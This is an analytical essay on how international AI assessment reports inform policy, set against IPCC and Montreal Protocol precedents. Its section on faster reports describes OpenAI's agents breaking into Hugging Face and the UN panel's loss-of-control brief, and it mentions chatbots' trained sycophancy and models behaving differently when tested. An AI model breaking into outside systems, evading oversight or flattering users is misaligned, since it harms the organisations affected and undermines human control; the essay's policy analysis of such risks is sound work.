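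Outside analysts have tested how reliable the measure is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. The improvement in the February report, from under ten minutes to half an hour, is mostly within that range, so it was a smaller advance than it appears, and increases beyond half an hour mean more.

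The measure's implications for ordinary work are less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, which others had estimated from other test scores, with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact multiples deserve some caution because the horizons were estimates and the company data covered a different mix of work. The longer estimates are consistent with the February report's warning about tidy test tasks.

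An IPCC author would probably have split this into three statements with different ratings: high confidence that the horizon is growing exponentially on software tasks with checkable answers, less confidence in its exact length, and low confidence in what it implies for a typical office. A minister could act on those statements, and the first would have held true in all three editions.

### How much evidence a rule needs

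Legislators still have to decide how much evidence to require before making a rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that governments that demand a very high standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find familiar harms easier to measure than new or diffuse ones, and companies hold much of the relevant data and choose what to release. The paper also points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

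"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for such rules, including a register of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It argues that these rules need less proof in advance than others because they mainly require developers to document and disclose what they do, and put few limits on what developers can build.

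Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues take a more favourable view of evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want legislators to prioritise evidence and base rules on scientific understanding rather than hype. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers who examine models.

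The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, and a legislature could pass most of the measures they both support without resolving their disagreement. Casper and Bommasani also worked together in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The papers seem to differ mostly over rules that restrict developers, such as a ban on releasing a model until it passes a test. Casper and his co-authors think evidence is missing partly because companies are secretive, so its absence should not count in the companies' favour. Bommasani and his co-authors put more weight on showing that the risk is real and that the rule would reduce it.

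METR's figures partly support each side. At the latest rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a government that waited for it to settle would wait indefinitely. But writing the headline number into law would have meant regulating performance on a test that may have little bearing on real work. The comparison with real work was possible only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish their data. Requiring large developers to report such figures regularly would be consistent with both papers, and it would help legislators more than another year of argument about the chart.

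### The UN panel's definition of AI

Lawmakers sometimes copy definitions from international bodies, so a panel's wording can affect legislation. The EU's AI Act, for example, closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system. Salvaggio compared these definitions with the UN panel's and found that the role of people had gradually disappeared from them. In 2019 the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and of systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design.

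Because of these omissions, Salvaggio worries that policymakers will overlook who is responsible. He also suspects that the wording reflects Bengio's concern with systems that depart from what their designers intended, and argues that warnings about such systems help the industry by making its products sound powerful.

He is right that the definition does not mention developers. Some later passages in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the same fault. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, without mentioning that companies trained them in ways that reward it.

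But the charge in Salvaggio's title, that the panel "erases human responsibility", is too strong. The members write that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". They describe AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", and cite a finding that refining a model after its initial training can make it up to 51% more persuasive. They also say that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility, and call for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Salvaggio himself quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. He believes the rest of the report undermines that statement, but these passages support it. The definition is compatible with Bengio's views, but that is weak evidence that he shaped it.

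The criticism is more useful as advice on drafting. A legislature that copied only the definition would omit the passages that acknowledge developers' role. This would do limited damage, because a law can assign duties elsewhere. The AI Act, for example, defines the providers and deployers of AI systems separately and places its obligations on them. Still, the panel could answer the objection by adding that people design and train these systems for purposes they choose.

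### Faster reports and lighter review

Both teams have added shorter formats because the evidence changes too quickly for a yearly report. Bengio's team published two Key Updates before its second full edition in February. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Officials who read them learned months before the full edition that developers had added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make weapons.

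The UN panel went further and assessed a single event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which EU regulators have since taken up. On 21 September, the panel released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which discussed the incident alongside wider research on AI agents.

Bengio explained the panel's concern in the United Nations' announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It also warned that a local failure could spread to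 other organisations and countries. It reviewed safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

In the brief, the members distinguished what had happened from what might happen later. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. Governments had this analysis within months, while they were still deciding what to do, whereas the IPCC would have needed years.

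One drawback of this speed is that the panel's announcement has no confidence ratings. The panel offers two explanations. The default one is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that today's training methods can give agents goals of their own. If the first explanation is enough, stricter rules on test environments would deal with most of the problem, but if the second also holds, such rules may fail against more capable agents. A minister therefore needs to know how sure the panel's members are of each. The panel also declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", wording that would have been hard to get through an IPCC approval session.

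Quick reports are also harder to compare with earlier ones. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Seven months later, the UN panel seemed far more alarmed, partly because of the incident and partly because it defined loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues meant systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, whereas the panel meant a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The incident does not meet the first definition, because people stopped it, but it may meet the second. A longer review would have given reviewers time to ask the panel to explain the difference.

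Lighter review also lets small mistakes through. The IPCC answered more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments on its 2021 report on the physical science. The UN panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version". The executive summary of its July report says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the chapter on the economy says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Review does not catch everything. The February report had far more reviewers, and it still gives the 50% time horizon as just over two hours in one place and two and a half in another.

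None of these errors changes a conclusion, but opponents of a report look for them. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error went uncorrected for nearly three years, and the uproar over it helped bring about an independent review of the organisation in 2010. The UN's AI panel has promised to update its report during the year, so it could correct a similar error within weeks if it invited outsiders to check the report.

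## What happened when global AI reports were presented to summits and the UN

Scientists have delivered a global assessment of AI to a major international meeting four times since May 2024. None of the meetings produced a binding rule. Over the first three meetings, the governments' joint texts focused less and less on the dangers described in the reports, while the evidence for them grew.

| Meeting | Report published | What came out of the meeting |
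|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 (interim) | Leaders' declaration, a statement by ministers of 27 countries and the EU, and safety pledges from 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Statement backed by about 60 countries, and large investment announcements |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 3 February 2026 | Declaration backed at first by 86 countries and two international organisations, and two voluntary commitments |
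| Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | An 18-page summary by the two co-chairs |

Each report came out between four days and about two weeks before its meeting. Diplomats usually start negotiating a declaration well before that, so a new finding had little chance of changing the text. Governments with a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel saw its drafts earlier, but a resemblance between a report and the declaration that followed is still weak evidence of influence.

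### Seoul and Paris

The interim report of May 2024 warned that no known method could guarantee that general-purpose AI would not cause harm. Days later in Seoul, ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They planned to work out thresholds for such risks. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

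This fits the interim report closely, but the 2023 Bletchley declaration had named biotechnology, cybersecurity and problems of control as concerns before Bengio's team had written anything. The report probably strengthened an agenda that governments already had. The 2026 edition found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

In Paris, the summit's statement matched the report much less closely. The January 2025 report covered three groups of risks: malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses, market concentration, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. The statement took up most of the third group, calling for AI that narrows digital divides, avoids market concentration and is environmentally sustainable. On safety, governments praised the earlier summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments, but included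 no warnings like the report's about biological weapons or loss of control. Britain, which had paid for the report, declined to sign, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address national security.

France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Courting investors gave France a reason to avoid publicity about catastrophic risk.

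### Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and went further in the same direction. The summit's declaration described secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust" but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). NewsX reported that India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment during the event. The United States and China endorsed the declaration, and the number of endorsing countries and organisations later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

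The most specific result was a pair of voluntary undertakings, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes them as separate from the declaration. Under the first, companies would share aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. The second concerned testing models in more languages and local settings. Neither restricts what a developer may release, but both would fill gaps in the evidence, and the next assessments may benefit more from them than from the declaration.

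Between the Seoul and Delhi summits, the International AI Safety Report presented more evidence of harm, but governments wrote less about it. This does not show that they rejected the science, because the signatories had also changed. They had grown from a group of mostly rich countries to nearly half the world's countries, and many of the newcomers worried more about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

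### Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a formal link to science that the summits lacked. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the UN panel together, and the panel must present its findings at every session of the Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, with more than 60 ministers.

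The panel makes no recommendations, so Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch of its preliminary report that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", according to a United Nations transcript. Governments, at least, prescribed nothing there. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They add that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms years earlier, so evidence was not the main thing missing.

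António Guterres made most of the policy recommendations himself. In his opening speech in Geneva, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for common methods of testing frontier systems, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies, and asked governments to support a global fund for skills, data and computing power. He also drew three warnings from the panel's report, about speed, power and truth. At the report's launch five days earlier, Ressa's three headlines had been that progress was not slowing, that power was concentrating and that "control is not guaranteed". Guterres did not give control, the finding that governments would find hardest to act on, a separate warning. He mentioned shrinking human oversight as part of his warning about speed, and his third warning was about AI-generated falsehoods.

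It faded further in the co-chairs' summary, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia published on 8 September. They listed four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do much for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and help.
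- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

The four points do not include the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The second point does resemble one of the panel's findings, that the divide between countries concerns the ability to shape AI as well as access to it. But governments had wanted this before they saw the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others chose safety. The organisers had also structured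 the consultations around the four themes they later used in Geneva, so the panel's findings had to fit an agenda that predated the report.

The panel's influence on child safety is also hard to establish, because the issue already had powerful backers. G7 leaders had called for protecting minors online two weeks before the report appeared. The panel linked flattering chatbots to severe mental health harms, Guterres made child safety his main example, and the co-chairs featured it prominently. The panel may have helped by giving more countries the same evidence.

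The claim of convergence on human rights is doubtful. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reviews statements that countries made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan referred to human rights. These omissions do not establish opposition, but the scholars found that only access to the technology came up often enough to support a shared commitment.

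The panel's shorter brief on AI agents reached a more powerful audience, the UN Security Council, which Bengio briefed on 23 September, two days after the brief's release. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, as president of the Council, had convened the meeting after agents broke into outside systems, so it owed at least as much to those events as to the brief. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on technical safety, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Those are policy recommendations, which he had said in July would politicise the panel's work. He may have been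 speaking for himself, but Xinhua identified him as the panel's co-chair, and most listeners would have found it hard to tell whether he was speaking for the panel.

### Citations in national policy

Governments have used the Safety Report more as a reference work than as a reason for a particular rule. Australia is a typical case. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a non-binding summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), and updated it in June 2026. The summary correctly states that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". A few lines later, officials write that the report's scenarios for 2030 highlight a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to "adopt appropriate risk management practices". The officials added this recommendation themselves, which is how the convention is meant to work, but a hurried reader could attribute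 it to the scientists.

In April 2025, Singapore hosted scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, states that it "builds on the International AI Safety Report". Participants could start from the report's agreed account of the risks and focus on what researchers should do about them.

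There is less evidence of influence on legislation. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting where participants discussed the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53. According to the summary, the rules draw on both the state's own expert report and the international one. The law's preamble credits the Californian group, so the international report probably influenced the statute indirectly, through the Californian one.

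Participants also said that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given rival states a common vocabulary, which may matter more than any single citation. But the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, and the summary cites no specific Chinese law or article, so the claim still needs to be verified.

The UN panel's report is only five months old, too recent for most legislatures to have passed a law that relies on it.

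### States that cannot test frontier models

The reports give most governments evidence that they cannot produce themselves. The British and American institutes test frontier models before release because developers have agreed to give them access. A ministry in a small country usually has no such agreement and few staff who could do the testing. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) argues that a UN assessment can reduce this disadvantage by letting countries negotiate from the same evidence. It cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any of the influential international processes on AI governance.

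A health ministry considering a chatbot for rural clinics, for example, can learn from the reports that fluent answers may be wrong, that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and that a tool needs to fit local referral systems and languages. It can then ask the supplier for evidence on each point, and cite a UN document if the supplier says the concerns are exaggerated. The panel published its executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French.

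The ministry cannot learn from a review of existing research whether this particular chatbot is safe for its own patients. Existing models and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages, according to the Fudan account, so the review has the same gap. Guterres said in Geneva that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build expertise. That expertise might eventually let some of them run their own tests.

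Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption behind much of this work, that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries. They want governments to ask first who profits and whether the technology works. The reports can help answer the second question, and a government could reasonably use them to decide against buying a system.

### What climate reports could do that AI reports cannot

The IPCC's first climate assessment, finished in August 1990, is the usual precedent for a scientific report that led to a treaty. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, and governments adopted the text in May 1992.

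In 1988 the General Assembly asked the IPCC for recommendations, including possible elements of a future climate convention, so the IPCC's first report included proposals that negotiators could use. The UN's AI panel is not allowed to make recommendations, and nobody is currently negotiating an AI treaty that its evidence could inform.

Even on climate change, governments did much less than the science implied was necessary. The 1990 report calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its current concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. In the convention, rich countries agreed only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. But they also promised to review whether their commitments were adequate in light of the best available science, which meant that governments had to respond to later findings at a set time and place. At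 the first review, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided that the commitments were not adequate and began the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol.

Governments may not endorse a report even when they have formally requested it. The parties to the UN climate convention invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The report appeared in October 2018, after government delegates had approved its summary line by line. It found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot. At the climate conference in Katowice two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, which in UN language means acknowledging a document without endorsing it.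 The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

Britain did act on the findings that stalled in Katowice. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 allowed ministers to change the national target for 2050 if there were significant developments in climate science. A week after the report came out, ministers asked their statutory advisers whether to do so. In June 2019, within nine months of the report's release, Parliament replaced the target of an 80% cut with one of net zero. Public protest and a government that wanted to act both helped, but the Act also allowed ministers to make the change through a short order instead of a new statute.

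The AI reports have so far had no such provisions. They can give officials common terms, put a subject on the agenda and support a government that already wants to act. They also make ignorance a poor excuse, which is what Guterres meant when he said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know". But they cannot make a government reply or a company hand over data, and ministers can ignore findings they dislike.

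A rule can require governments to respond to a scientific report without prescribing a policy. Britain's climate law also requires the government to answer its advisers' progress reports in writing by a fixed date. If the General Assembly asked its members to do the same for the AI panel's main findings, each government could still disagree but would be expected to give reasons. Some would ignore the request, but there would be a record that they had not replied.

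### What is scheduled for New York

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs in October 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they must run the meeting and also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

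The common understandings will test the panel's influence better than Geneva did. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue could write their summary on their own authority. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that they admitted countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. This time governments must agree on the content, so they will have to decide whether to include a finding such as the weakness of current safeguards. An argument like the one in Katowice is quite possible. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because its mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

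The panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue. Besides its briefs on child safety and the environment, the panel plans one on how well different methods of governing AI work. That brief may be the most useful to negotiators, who have heard much more about risks than about which rules reduce them. But if the panel again publishes five days before the meeting, the talks on the common understandings will be nearly over. Publishing in February or March would give delegates time to use the findings, but would leave out a few months of new evidence.

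## How the ozone treaty tied its controls to regular assessments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. It requires governments to review those limits every few years against new expert assessments, and they can tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. The AI reports lack this kind of legal provision. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of these chemicals, by 1998. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would phase out almost all CFCs by 1996.

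Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to research but limited no chemicals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the convention left restrictions to later agreements, called protocols. In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission became the first to sign the Montreal Protocol.

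### From expert panels to binding limits

Article 6 of the original Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

Article 2(9) lets the parties act on the assessments by cutting a listed chemical further, which the treaty calls an adjustment. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) instead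 requires it to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical to the treaty is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A government that dislikes an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty after four years, but none has.

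Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), organised the first panels in 1988, before the treaty took effect. They covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the technology and economics panels later merged. UNEP had to send governments the combined findings at least eight months before their 1990 meeting in London, whereas the UN's AI panel published its first report five days before the meeting in Geneva.

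The panels also gave negotiators material to work on without having to recommend policies themselves. According to UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989), a working group of governments met in Nairobi in August 1989 to merge the four reports and recommend changes to the treaty. The scientists settled their own conclusions at a week-long review meeting and, unlike at the IPCC, governments did not approve the wording.

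### How the limit on CFCs tightened

UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), which the panels wrote themselves, presents their findings alongside the governments' decisions. The limits below are for developed countries and use 1986 consumption as the baseline.

| Meeting | Limits on the main CFCs | Scientific findings | Technical findings |
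|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 | Continued growth in CFCs would probably cause large ozone losses in later decades | Possible substitutes existed but needed expensive safety tests |
| London, 1990 | Cuts of 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 | Chlorine and bromine from human sources caused the Antarctic hole; winter ozone was falling in the north | Factories could clean electronics without CFCs |
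| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cuts of 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 | Ozone was falling outside the tropics in both hemispheres, in summer as well as winter | Substitutes would allow a virtual phase-out between 1995 and 1997 |

The evidence was weakest when governments took the first step. In 1985 scientists could not yet distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, and they could not explain the Antarctic hole. They predicted that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious damage, and warned that recovery would take decades or centuries because the gases last so long. Governments agreed to cut CFCs by half largely because of that prediction.

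By the London meeting, researchers had traced the Antarctic hole to human emissions. A 50 percent cut would also have let atmospheric chlorine keep rising, so governments replaced it with a complete phase-out. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which reprints the decision, shows that it took effect in March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The parties also promised to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

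In Copenhagen in 1992, governments brought forward the deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to 1996, which was within the period that engineers had called feasible. The environmental effects panel had estimated that a lasting 10% fall in ozone would cause a 26% rise in non-melanoma skin cancers. Governments also moved the phase-out of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 2000 to 1994. Engineers had already shown that people could test fire equipment and train with it without releasing halons.

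None of this proves that the reports caused the decisions. In the London text, the parties state that they acted on the basis of the assessments, but the treaty required them to base any adjustment on assessments. Companies also had commercial reasons to switch. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, was well placed to sell the substitutes, and many multinationals gave up the chemicals faster than the treaty required. Still, the deadlines closely match the technical findings, and governments had the reports in time to use them, so the reports' influence is much more plausible here than at the AI summits.

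The total amount of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund supported by richer countries paid their extra costs.

### What the engineers added

Atmospheric scientists could tell governments how much chlorine the ozone layer could withstand, but not whether a refrigerator would work without CFCs. Industry had been answering that question in ways that served its own interests. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that European aerosol makers denied that alternatives existed while selling CFC-free products in the United States, which had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Ministers had no easy way to check such claims, much as California's legislators could not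 check forecasts that AI firms would leave the state.

The technology panel gave governments a second opinion from people who understood the products. Its committees on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons had members from industry, government and universities. They reported which substitutes worked for each use and how soon factories could switch.

Tolba favoured industry and military experts from organisations that had already promised to phase out the chemicals, which made members less likely to declare every substitute impossible. This choice also introduced a bias, because a company that has invested in a replacement wants governments to ban the original. Andersen and his co-authors, who worked inside the ozone system for years, praise the panels' independence and say little about this bias.

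The panel also made early deadlines easier to accept. From 1992 the parties could exempt essential uses, which were those that had no feasible alternative and were either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The panel's engineers reviewed each request, so governments could set a deadline for when most users were ready to switch and consider the remaining users case by case.

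### Methyl bromide and conflicts of interest

Methyl bromide was a much harder test of this arrangement than CFCs had been. Farmers use it to kill pests in soil before planting, and exporters use it to fumigate goods. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, after scientists identified it as a significant cause of ozone loss, and the technology panel set up a committee on it in 1993. Whether an alternative works depends on the crop, the soil and the climate, so the committee needed people with industry experience. Many of them worked with growers or suppliers who wanted to keep the chemical, while others had alternatives to sell.

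Estimates of how much methyl bromide damages the ozone layer fell during the debate over controlling it. The treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from a tonne of it with that from a tonne of a standard CFC. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, governments lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995. Three years later, the scientific panel's best estimate was 0.4. The panel published that figure even though it helped the chemical's defenders, which is some evidence that the panel was not simply building a case for tighter controls.

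Governments had agreed in 1997 that developed countries would end most uses of methyl bromide by 2005. The technology panel had by then identified alternatives for everything except quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the phase-out did not cover. But governments could request "critical use" exemptions if losing methyl bromide would seriously disrupt a market and growers had no feasible alternative. The committee had to recommend whether to grant each request, so its members' judgements could now determine whether particular growers could keep using the chemical and particular suppliers could keep selling it to them.

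Governments were at least as much of a problem as the experts. *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*, a set of notes for a law course, describes countries that had made progress on replacements but feared being undercut by competitors who asked for exemptions instead. The parties could not agree on the first round of exemptions in 2003 and had to hold a special meeting the following March.

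They dealt with the experts' conflicts through disclosure and recusal. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the current rules, which date from 2012:

- Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.
- Every year they disclose relevant jobs, shares, patents and consultancies, including their partners', and they report any important change within 30 days.
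- They may withhold confidential information, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the related topic.
- A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest.
- If talks fail to settle a case, three quarters of the other panel members can bar a colleague from a defined area of work. Committee chairs can do the same to ordinary committee members, who may appeal to the panel.
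- A barred member may still answer questions if the others ask.

Under the last rule, an engineer can still contribute knowledge but cannot vote. Reports must also reflect minority views, and the main panel corrects only errors and style in a committee's report before forwarding it to governments.

These rules have weaknesses. The parties adopted this version more than 20 years after the first panels met, and a three-quarters vote is hard to reach when the voters are colleagues. No recusal rule can stop a government from seeking an exemption for its own farmers. But the arrangement shows that governments can nominate experts and write their code of conduct without editing the experts' findings. The negotiators of the UN's AI panel refused any channel for governments, and the panel still has no published rules of this kind.

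### Whether ozone is a good model for AI

Proposals for governing AI borrow different parts of the ozone system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the ozone system's scientific panel as a possible model for a Commission on Frontier AI. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a framework convention followed by detailed protocols, the sequence governments used in Vienna and Montreal. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis cite the end of CFCs as a precedent for a single international developer of advanced AI.

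Governments agreed to the first cuts in CFCs before scientists had established what caused the hole in the ozone layer, and they did not agree on a complete phase-out until 1990. HFCs, which were used in place of CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed to phase them down in 2016. The MAGIC proposal simplifies this history by saying that scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and that the world agreed to phase them out and moved to safer chemicals called HFCs.

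One of the closer parallels between ozone and AI is the small number of producers. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* argues that ozone was easier to deal with than climate change partly because few companies made the chemicals, so fewer could block a deal. Only a handful of companies train frontier models today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, argues that AI involves more diverse actors and stronger competition than earlier environmental problems. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different parts of the industry. Controls on the few leading developers would not reach everyone who uses the models they release, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, whereas each tonne of CFCs has to be made in a factory.

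The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because its members had to stop importing CFCs from them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, in which an international body would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

Substitutes are a bigger difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists identifiable alternatives among the conditions for Montreal's success. In 1987, a team of experts from five countries estimated that the substitute chemicals would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for under $2 a kilogram. Governments did not need every replacement to be ready, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop more. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 about 85% of the former uses had moved to quite different methods or had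 ended because they were unnecessary.

Nobody can yet offer a company a frontier model that does the same work with a known, lower risk. On a smaller scale, engineers on a technology panel for AI could still report which safeguards work, at what cost, and which developers already use them, so that a regulator would know what it could reasonably require. The technology panel seems more promising to copy than the scientific panel, because governments already have two international reports on AI's risks but far less independent advice on what developers can practically do about them.

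The things that matter in AI are also harder to measure. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to what it chose to control. Countries report how much of each chemical they produce and consume, and nobody has to prove whose emissions thinned the ozone. Officials can compare the reports with trade statistics and independent measurements of the air. In 1998 those measurements showed more of two CFC substitutes than the reported emissions could explain.

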